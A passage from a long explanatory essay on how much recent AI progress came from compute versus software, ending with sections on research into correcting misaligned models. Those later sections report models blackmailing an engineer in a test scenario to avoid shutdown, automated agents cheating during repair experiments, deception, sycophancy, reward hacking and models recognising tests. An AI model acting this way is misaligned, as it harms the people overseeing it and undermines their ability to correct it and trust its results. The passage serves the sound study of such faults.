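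The other method is to write an equation for how capability depends on compute and time, and fit it to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a relationship that other researchers had already established. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model gets bigger and as it trains on more text:

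error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here *N* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that better software has the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by fixed percentages each year, and looked for the percentages that best fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two percentages together give the growth in effective compute.

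"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year. Work cited by Tadepalli gives a similar central figure for image recognition, a halving every 9 months. At small scale, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

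The effects of compute and software are hard to separate by fitting an equation, because both improved at the same time. If a farmer uses more fertiliser and better seed every year, the farmer can't tell from the harvests alone how much each contributed. To find out, the farmer would have to sow the same seed with different amounts of fertiliser.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found a rough equivalent in Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained several sizes of each version with the same algorithms and data, so the differences within a version come mainly from compute. They used the equation

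capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the capability that extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the software. Their capability scores come from the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale. Three LLaMA versions gave an average *k* of 0.168. With that value, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year among the leading models, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

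The estimate of software progress depends heavily on *k*. The value from LLaMA 2 alone gives an improvement of 4× a year, and the value from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Allowing for statistical error as well widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Estimating *k* from all models together lowers the figure for leading models to 2.7×, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so some of the improvement from software is counted as coming from compute.

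### Why the estimates range so widely

In an essay reviewing the field for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who led both of these studies, gives a rough best guess of about 10× a year now, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Unlike his 2024 figure, this guess covers *post-training*, the stage after the main training run when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training has become a major source of progress, but developers publish too little about it for anyone to measure a trend. Ho notes that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests.

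Comparing OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 avoids much of the statistics. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates a software gain of 2× to 5× a year from gpt-oss-20b and similar models.

He also reports a serious objection from Parker Whitfill to his 2024 paper. He and his co-authors had assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that they don't, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

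In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They estimated that some large developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small ones. Even after they allowed for the developer and the date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. Progress shared by all developers was only 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year. The researchers divided the data into three periods, and all of that gain appeared between the first and second. Software progress probably didn't stop in the middle of 2024, so this is a sign of how noisy the data are.

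The highest estimates measure a different quantity, catch-up progress. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the tracking method on models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 60×. He expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

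These rates measure *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the cost of matching an existing level of ability falls. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and use *distillation*, which is training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation helps much less in building the world's most capable model, because there is no better model to learn from. Catch-up progress therefore affects how soon many organisations could build a dangerous system after the first one exists, but we can infer little from it about how many rounds of correction the leading developers will have before that first system exists.

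Some readers of the LessWrong version thought Scher's figures were too high even for catch-up, partly because developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. But Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, agreed that 3× was too low.

| Estimate | What it covers | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Main training runs, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) |
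| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models, mostly since 2023 | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | not given as a yearly range |
| Ho, in Epoch AI's essay | All training, by judgement | about 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, for his forecast of 20×) |

### Dividing progress between compute and software

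The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the growth in training compute for the largest models as about 5× a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite 4× to 5× since 2010. At 4.5× a year, one can calculate compute's share of the growth in effective compute. Because compute and software multiply each other, the calculation uses logarithms:

compute's share = log 4.5 ÷ (log 4.5 + log of yearly software gain)

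Compute accounts for about 58% of the growth if software improves 3× a year, and about 40% if it improves 10× a year. Across Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50×, compute's share ranges from 68% down to 28%, so we can't tell from these data whether compute or software has contributed more.

Suppose that at the present pace AI is three years from some dangerous level, which leaves time for 12 three-month rounds of correction. If software has been improving 3× a year and then stops improving, growth in compute alone will take 5.2 years to cover the same distance, enough for about 21 rounds. If software has been improving 10× a year, compute alone will take 7.6 years, enough for about 30 rounds. Developers would gain more time from a halt in software progress if software had been improving faster, but recent experience would then give less support to the idea that progress could come mainly from compute.

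Over a longer period, compute seems to have mattered somewhat more. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023 better software was worth about 22,000 times as much compute, while training compute itself grew about a millionfold. That gives compute a little under two-thirds of the growth. Another calculation, based on how much each factor reduced the prediction error between pairs of well-known models, puts compute's share at 60% to 95%. Ho and colleagues caution that the 22,000 figure comes from extending a trend, since no single comparison in their data shows a software gain of even 10,000 times.

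Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for even more, 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, the top performers in the earliest and latest periods they studied. On their scale, extra compute added 2.9 points, shared software progress added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. GPT-4.5's relatively inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3 points, for a net gain of about 2.5.

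This comparison exaggerates how much compute contributes in an ordinary year. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 were released less than two years apart, but GPT-4.5's estimated training compute is about 5,000 times Llama 2's. At 4.5× a year, that increase would take more than five and a half years. Either Llama 2 was far smaller than the largest models of its time, or the estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is much too high, or both. That estimate is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the most doubtful estimates, and compute was still the largest factor. They had left out reasoning models, and when they added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on compute.

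### How little came from better chips

So far "compute" has meant hardware in the loose sense, with growth from any cause. Better chips are a small part of that. Epoch AI's earlier figures put the yearly growth in chip speed at about 1.4× and in the length of training runs at about 1.5×. If total training compute grows 4.5× a year, everything else must grow about 2.1× a year. Most of that is money for more chips. (Epoch AI's own figure for the number of chips is 1.7×, so the 2.1× also includes some mismatch between estimates.)

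| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share if software improves 3× | Share if software improves 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4× | 13% | 9% |
| Longer training runs | 1.5× | 16% | 11% |
| Bigger budgets and other causes | 2.1× | 29% | 20% |
| Software | 3× or 10× | 42% | 60% |

Price-performance has improved at a similar pace, about 1.5× a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that rate, better chips would account for 16% or 11% of the total.

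Hardware-driven growth in the strict sense would therefore be very different from recent growth. Better chips alone, improving 1.4× a year, would take about 23 years to produce the three years of progress in the example above if software has been improving 3× a year, and about 34 years if it has been improving 10×. Most of the millionfold rise in training compute between 2014 and 2023 also came from developers buying more chips and using them for longer. Better chips, improving 1.4× to 1.5× a year, would have raised compute only about 20- to 60-fold over those nine or ten years.

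### Signs that the mix has changed

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that leading models improved about twice as fast after April 2024, gaining 0.69 units of capability a year, up from 0.35. If compute grew 4.5× a year throughout, and each increase in compute was worth as much as before, software progress would have had to rise from about 1.8× a year to about 13× to explain the change. Compute's share of total progress would then have fallen from about 72% to 37%. This calculation is rough, and the method they used to detect the acceleration also wrongly detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

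OpenAI's models from 2025 provide similar evidence, because GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored higher. If GPT-5 used a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, it used about 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4.5 used about 40 times as many, according to the estimate that Mertens and colleagues adopted. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, GPT-4.5 used four times as many operations as GPT-5. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about a year's progress at the average pace. More training compute can't explain any of that gain. In early 2026, Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

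Hardware still contributed in a way these figures don't count. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, which takes extra compute each time. Training compute doesn't include this, so the calculation counts the whole improvement as software. A developer with few chips might have found the same training methods but been unable to offer the resulting model to millions of people.

It is unclear whether the change lasted into 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, and developers of closed models seldom publish them. The world's stock of AI chips has kept growing fast, but developers can use chips for experiments and serving customers as well as training. If they used many of the new chips for much larger training runs in 2026, compute may have regained its earlier share of progress, but outsiders could not reliably tell.

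### Better data as an explanation

An estimated software efficiency gain of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with what researchers have invented. At that rate, software should have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models have fairly similar designs.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from data. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web. They now filter that text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add *synthetic data*, which other models generate, often for the specific tasks developers want a model to do well. Ho, who sets out Millidge's case in Epoch AI's essay, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on, and that the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

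Distillation shows how much the right data can reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only about 3% of the training compute. But researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, although it couldn't have learned what it did without the large one. Some of what they call software progress therefore comes from compute that a developer used earlier to train another model.

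Ho finds Millidge's explanation plausible but incomplete. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. He thinks another part of the gain came from a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggest this too. In Ho's 2024 work with Besiroglu, most of the gain seemed to come from needing less data. That fits Millidge's view, but small changes to the calculation could reverse the result. Their method also couldn't distinguish better data from algorithms that make better use of the same data.

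If Millidge is right, a shortage of new algorithms wouldn't by itself make progress hardware-driven, because developers could still buy or generate better data. Data aimed at particular tasks could make a model much better at those tasks without changing its other abilities much, and developers might look for new faults in the wrong places.

The implications for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware are mixed. Much of the best data takes human work and money to produce, and automated researchers can't get more of either just by running more copies of themselves. But Ho suggests that AI systems might learn to build good practice tasks on their own, and could then improve quickly without larger training runs.

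### What the unexplained part can show

When researchers fit an equation to software progress, they estimate it as a residual, the improvement left after subtracting the part that compute explains. This residual includes the effects of better algorithms and better data. It also includes the effects of compute spent on larger models that taught smaller ones, the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions, and any tuning to benchmarks that doesn't make a model more useful.

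Tuning models to benchmarks may explain only a small part of the measured progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models' results on benchmarks that leading companies publicise with their results on other benchmarks. Models seemed only 0.12 units more capable on the publicised ones, which is two or three months' progress, and the difference could have been chance. Mistakes about compute could matter far more. If researchers overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of three, a true software gain of 6× will look like a gain of 2×.

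Several methods with different weaknesses all suggest that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and the whole effect is unlikely to be an error. This is good evidence that something other than training compute has made models much better, and that recent progress did not come almost entirely from hardware.

But the figures of 58% and 40% describe how compute and software grew together, and don't predict how either would have grown alone. Researchers found many software improvements by running experiments on the extra chips, and investors paid for the chips partly because better software had made the models worth using. If compute had stopped growing in 2020, software would probably have improved more slowly than the residual suggests, and companies might have bought far fewer chips if software had stopped improving.

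In other areas of computing, researchers have separated hardware from software more directly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), as described by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, tested programs that solve a type of logic problem. They ran modern programs on computers from about 1999 and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. The equivalent for AI would be to train one model with 2020 methods and 2026 compute, and another with 2026 methods and 2020 compute. Training the first would be enormously expensive, and nobody is known to have tried it at close to full scale.

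## Experiments on whether software gains depend on compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares old and new network designs directly, though only in small models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained each design at several sizes and measured how much compute it needed to reach a given prediction error. They counted operations, so their results concern hardware in the loose sense.

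A *scale-dependent innovation* is a software improvement whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. For example, a method might save a tenth of the compute in a small training run and nine-tenths in a very large one. Only a developer who has enough compute for the very large run would benefit much from it. By contrast, if a method halved the compute needed for every run, large or small, a developer with no new chips would get the full benefit immediately. If most software progress is scale-dependent, slow growth in hardware would slow software progress too.

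### Putting old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers and replaced its parts, one at a time, with older versions. Most replacements made a modest difference. An older way of encoding word order raised the compute needed by 44%, an older rule for adjusting the network's numbers raised it by 67%, and rescaling the network's internal signals at a later point raised it by 87%. An older schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

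The gains also overlapped. Based on the separate tests, a Transformer without four of its newer parts should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Researchers who multiply the gains from separate tests can therefore overstate progress considerably.

### Old and new designs at several sizes

The bigger difference was between the Transformer and the LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a fixed-size summary from each word to the next, whereas a Transformer can use all the earlier words directly when it processes each word.

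Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. The largest run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, judging by the model size and the amount of training text. Training Grok 4 took more than two billion times as many.

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute (6.3 in an earlier version of the paper) to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶. These figures come from lines fitted through many runs, which imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

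The Transformer with four older parts was slightly less efficient than the modern one, by about the same proportion at every size. Changing the rule for adjusting the network's weights also made about the same difference at every size.

The other scale-dependent innovation was a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute train a model about 5.4 times as big on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla found that model size and text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each.

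Kaplan's mistake hardly mattered in training runs of around 10¹⁸ operations, but it matters more in larger runs. By the formula in Gundlach's paper, switching to the Chinchilla rule has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and by about 18 at 10²⁴.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They also added an estimate from other research for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The shares in the table are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply.

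| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Newer Transformer parts and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations make up 88% of the total. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from past models is still 6.5 times the total. Better data or many small improvements may explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ operations, software progress over the same period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues expect from ten years of better chips.

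### How much a halt in software research would slow AI

Some of the measured software progress may therefore have come from developers getting more out of the Transformer as their compute grew, rather than from new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that share one design and differ only in compute, which grows about fourfold a year. The models seem to gain 63% in software efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but show no gain when compared with ordinary Transformers.

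This means a halt in software research would not end all software gains while compute kept growing. In the previous section's example, AI was three years from a dangerous level, with compute growing 4.5× a year and software efficiency 3×. Suppose that a factor of 1.63 in the yearly software gain comes from using existing designs at larger scale, and the remaining factor of 1.84 from new inventions. Software efficiency would then still grow 1.63× a year if inventions stopped but compute kept growing, and 1.84× a year if compute stopped growing but inventions continued.

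| What stops | Time to the dangerous level if software gains don't depend on scale | Time if a factor of 1.63 a year depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| New inventions | 5.2 years, about 21 three-month rounds | 3.9 years, about 16 rounds |
| Growth in compute | 7.1 years, about 28 rounds | nearly 13 years, about 51 rounds |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 63% depends on the comparison with LSTMs and the threefold rate comes from a different method. But if the experiments are right, a halt in software research would give developers less extra time than the earlier calculation suggested, and a halt in compute growth would give them more. If compute grew only through better chips, at 1.4× a year, the apparent gain from using old inventions at larger scale would be about 12% a year instead of 63%.

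### A model in which software waits for compute

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for an extreme case of this dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. The usual formula for effective compute is A × T. In the table, *A* doubles every year, while *T* stops growing after year 2 and then jumps eightfold in year 5.

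| Year | Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Usual formula, A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 5 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Under the usual formula, capability keeps doubling while compute stays constant. In the extreme case, capability stays at 64, the square of the compute, no matter how much the algorithms improve. When the developer buys more chips, capability rises 64-fold in a year in the extreme case, compared with 16-fold under the usual formula. Until then, the algorithms that researchers found in years 3 and 4 are a stock of software that existing hardware can't fully exploit, which is the reverse of a hardware overhang.

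Better chips alone can't increase compute eightfold in a year. But if better algorithms are already available, capability grows with the square of compute, so chips that improve 1.4× a year raise it by 1.96×. Hardware still sets the pace, but a thousandfold rise in capability takes about 10 years instead of 20.

### Doubts about the experiments

The extrapolation covers almost five orders of magnitude, from about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to 1.3 × 10²², so a small error in the slope of either line can produce a very large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the slopes by 25%. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they held performance at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× without that constraint. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain, so their large share is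 better supported than the estimated total.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of the adjustments separately for each design and tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse, but they accept that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap. Researchers also long thought that the older rule for adjusting a Transformer's numbers was much worse than the newer one, until others found settings that made it nearly as good.

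Other experiments had mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which changing the design or training method hardly affected how fast performance improved with scale, and one on speech in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. They also cite *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes advances that depend on compute from those that don't. It found gains of about 1.7× from individual parts such as the newer encoding of word order. It estimated the gain from LSTM to Transformer at 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ operations, and suggested that the benefit of such a large change might depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' trend lines put that gain at about 77× at 2017 compute levels, so the two estimates agree only roughly.

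The experiments also leave out much of recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data, and their list of innovations ends in 2023, so it excludes reasoning models and most of post-training. If better data has driven most of the gains since then, as Millidge argues, a comparison of network designs captures little of the progress of the last three years. One team claims a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own dataset, although most of the older web datasets in its study were within a factor of three of one another. Other work suggests that carefully selecting data can change the slope of the scaling curve.

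Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing. Before larger computers were available, they had little reason to look for methods that would help only at that scale, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware may still be possible. Past dependence on scale is evidence against this, but all of that evidence comes from a period when researchers could expect more compute every year.

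### What people and AI agents found on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how software progresses when hardware is fixed. METR (2026) studied the 82 records set from May 2024 to April 2026, when contestants made training 33 times as fast on the same eight chips. METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the records between them. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing in total. Contestants commonly experimented on a single chip and used all eight only for final tests.

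This is evidence against the view that software needs ever more compute to improve, but much of the 33-fold gain came from ideas that other people had already worked out. Until about January 2025, contestants mostly imported or adapted known techniques, and a 1% speedup cost around $200 of their labour. Later they relied more on their own inventions, and each 1% cost about $2,500. Over the 15 months of this later period, they cut training time by 57%, making training about 2.3 times as fast.

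The effort needed for each further 1% improvement stayed roughly the same as the record fell from 3 minutes to about 1.5. METR had expected it to rise and doubts that it would stay level over a wider range. The estimate is rough because it relies on two people's memories and a language model's guesses at how long each change took, and it leaves out most of the time contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas.

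METR also had six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. It measured each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which an AI agent achieves more improvement than people would for the same money, and above which it achieves less. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips.

When METR checked the results, it found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation in running times. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of it. He described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they were less useful for other models than human contributions were.

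The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. METR's test also covers only agents working alone. METR (2026) reported in an earlier note that contestants had credited four recent records to AI agents.

Experiments took about 70% to 90% of the spending in most of METR's runs. METR thinks its set-up wasted much of this money, and that a more efficient one would have cost less without making the final speedup much larger. In this contest, at least, having 32 chips didn't make up for a shortage of good ideas. The result is weak evidence about leading models, because a proper test on those can require far more computing power than a contestant could rent.

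### Surprises at the next scale

If large software gains need large amounts of compute, developers are less likely to be surprised by a sudden leap in AI capabilities on the chips they already have. Even if AI systems invented a series of better algorithms, a developer would need bigger training runs to get the full benefit. Overseers who count chips could then estimate more firmly the upper limit of what a new model could do. Organisations with little compute would also gain less from copying the leading developers' methods, so fewer of them could build a dangerous system soon after the leaders did.

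The surprise could instead come with the next large training run. Developers try out new methods on small models because large runs are expensive. A developer who tested the Chinchilla rule at 10²⁰ operations would see an advantage of 1.2×, but at 10²⁴ the advantage would be about 18×. Safeguards based on the small test might be far too weak for the large run. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small runs and better in large ones, in which case a small test would not reveal the improvement.

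Testing at several sizes helps. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM showed up in experiments that took three days on eight chips of a 2017 model, and a developer who saw the gap widen there would expect it to keep widening. The Chinchilla rule is less reassuring. By the same formula, its advantage shrinks from about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ operations to almost nothing at 10¹⁸ before it starts to grow. A researcher who compared those two sizes would have concluded that the choice of rule didn't matter in large runs.

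Developers can reduce this danger by raising compute in smaller steps. If they went from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations in tenfold steps, the advantage of the Chinchilla rule would grow from 1.2× to 1.8×, 3.4×, 7.3× and 18×. No step would multiply the effect of the extra compute by more than about 2.4. If compute grew only through better chips, each step would take almost seven years, enough for more than 25 three-month rounds of correction. A developer with enough money could skip the intermediate steps and get the whole 18-fold advantage in a single training run.

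## Experiments in correcting misaligned models

Raising compute in small steps helps developers only if their fixes work and keep working in the next, larger model. Researchers test this by finding or planting a fault in a model, trying to train it out, and measuring what remains. They need to know whether the fix removed the fault and whether a developer could tell. A developer who sees that a fix failed loses one round of correction, but one who doesn't notice stops looking, and the fault may pass into a stronger system.

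### Catching faults with several checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy for early human-level AI that depends on trial and error. The developer trains a model to be helpful and honest and audits it during training, through methods such as adversarial testing and inspection of the network's internal workings. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes the training and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and restarts the process if a serious warning sign appears.

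The strategy relies on two predictions: that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model that no longer produces them will very probably be aligned. Anthropic doesn't expect any single check to be reliable, but thinks that about half a dozen largely independent checks would catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human-expert ability.

Using several checks helps much more if their misses are independent. If each check independently misses a misaligned model 40% of the time, two checks both miss it 16% of the time, and six all miss it 0.4% of the time. But if all six fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises tests, six checks are no better than one.

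Repeated attempts to train a model that passes the checks select for faults that the checks miss, as repeated training on human ratings does. The table shows the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned, assuming that misses are independent and aligned models always pass.

| Number of checks | If half of all attempts produce an aligned model | If one attempt in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 14% | 94% |
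| Six | 0.4% | 29% |

Developers don't know how often their training produces an aligned model, but a long run of failures suggests that it rarely does. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent, varied checks might make thousands of attempts without seriously weakening those checks, while one with only two or three checks might be misled after a few attempts.

Anthropic expects both predictions to become less reliable once AI systems reason much better than people. Before then, the strategy is meant to produce trustworthy AI researchers who could help with the harder problem.

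### Automated repair of ten known faults

AI systems can already do some of this repair work when the fault is well understood. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and tried again.

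Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on a hidden benchmark and on Petri, a tool that tests a model for misbehaviour in simulated situations.

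The agents reduced all ten faults. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores, according to Anthropic, so some faults nearly disappeared and others mostly remained. Results also improved on the hidden benchmarks and, in almost every case, on the Petri audits. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which supports using several different checks.

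Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results or revising them. The agents could try repeatedly, and their reported score was the best of about 150, which favours lucky results. The 85% figure also comes from a search for the best method, while the 20% figure is an average over people. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both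 improved the benchmarks and passed the test of general abilities, so the agents could beat the humans just by scoring above zero and passing that test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Opus 4.8 is 2 points ahead of Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about two and a half months of progress at 10 points a year. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests that AI could shorten the repair stage of a correction round from months to days, at least for faults that a developer can measure. But Sonnet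 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the comparison is weak evidence about other faults.

The paper's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. A monitoring model caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, though none of the reported results came from those attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If so, automation would shorten the rounds of trial and error by much less.

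Some research can't rely on benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't.

### Treating the cause of blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this.

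Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in three test scenarios, which included blackmail and sabotage. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across the scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this training text, it fell to about 1%.

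Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. A model trained on imitations of a test may score well only because it has learned the test. These examples hardly resembled the test, so the good score is better evidence that the model's behaviour changed more widely. The model trained to give advice also did better in a broader automated assessment.

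Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those imitations. The training made the blackmail test less useful without fully correcting the underlying problem.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of conversations, while customers were increasingly using the models as *agents*, which carry out tasks with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety exercises helped, even though the model never needed the tools. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through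 later training.

Correcting this fault did not remove every similar one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports several other kinds of failure in simulated work by newer models from multiple companies. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such failures, so the results don't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

### Faults that remain in some contexts

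A fix can also work in most situations and fail in a few. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers studied models that had learned *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). The models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to the original tasks, a spread that researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

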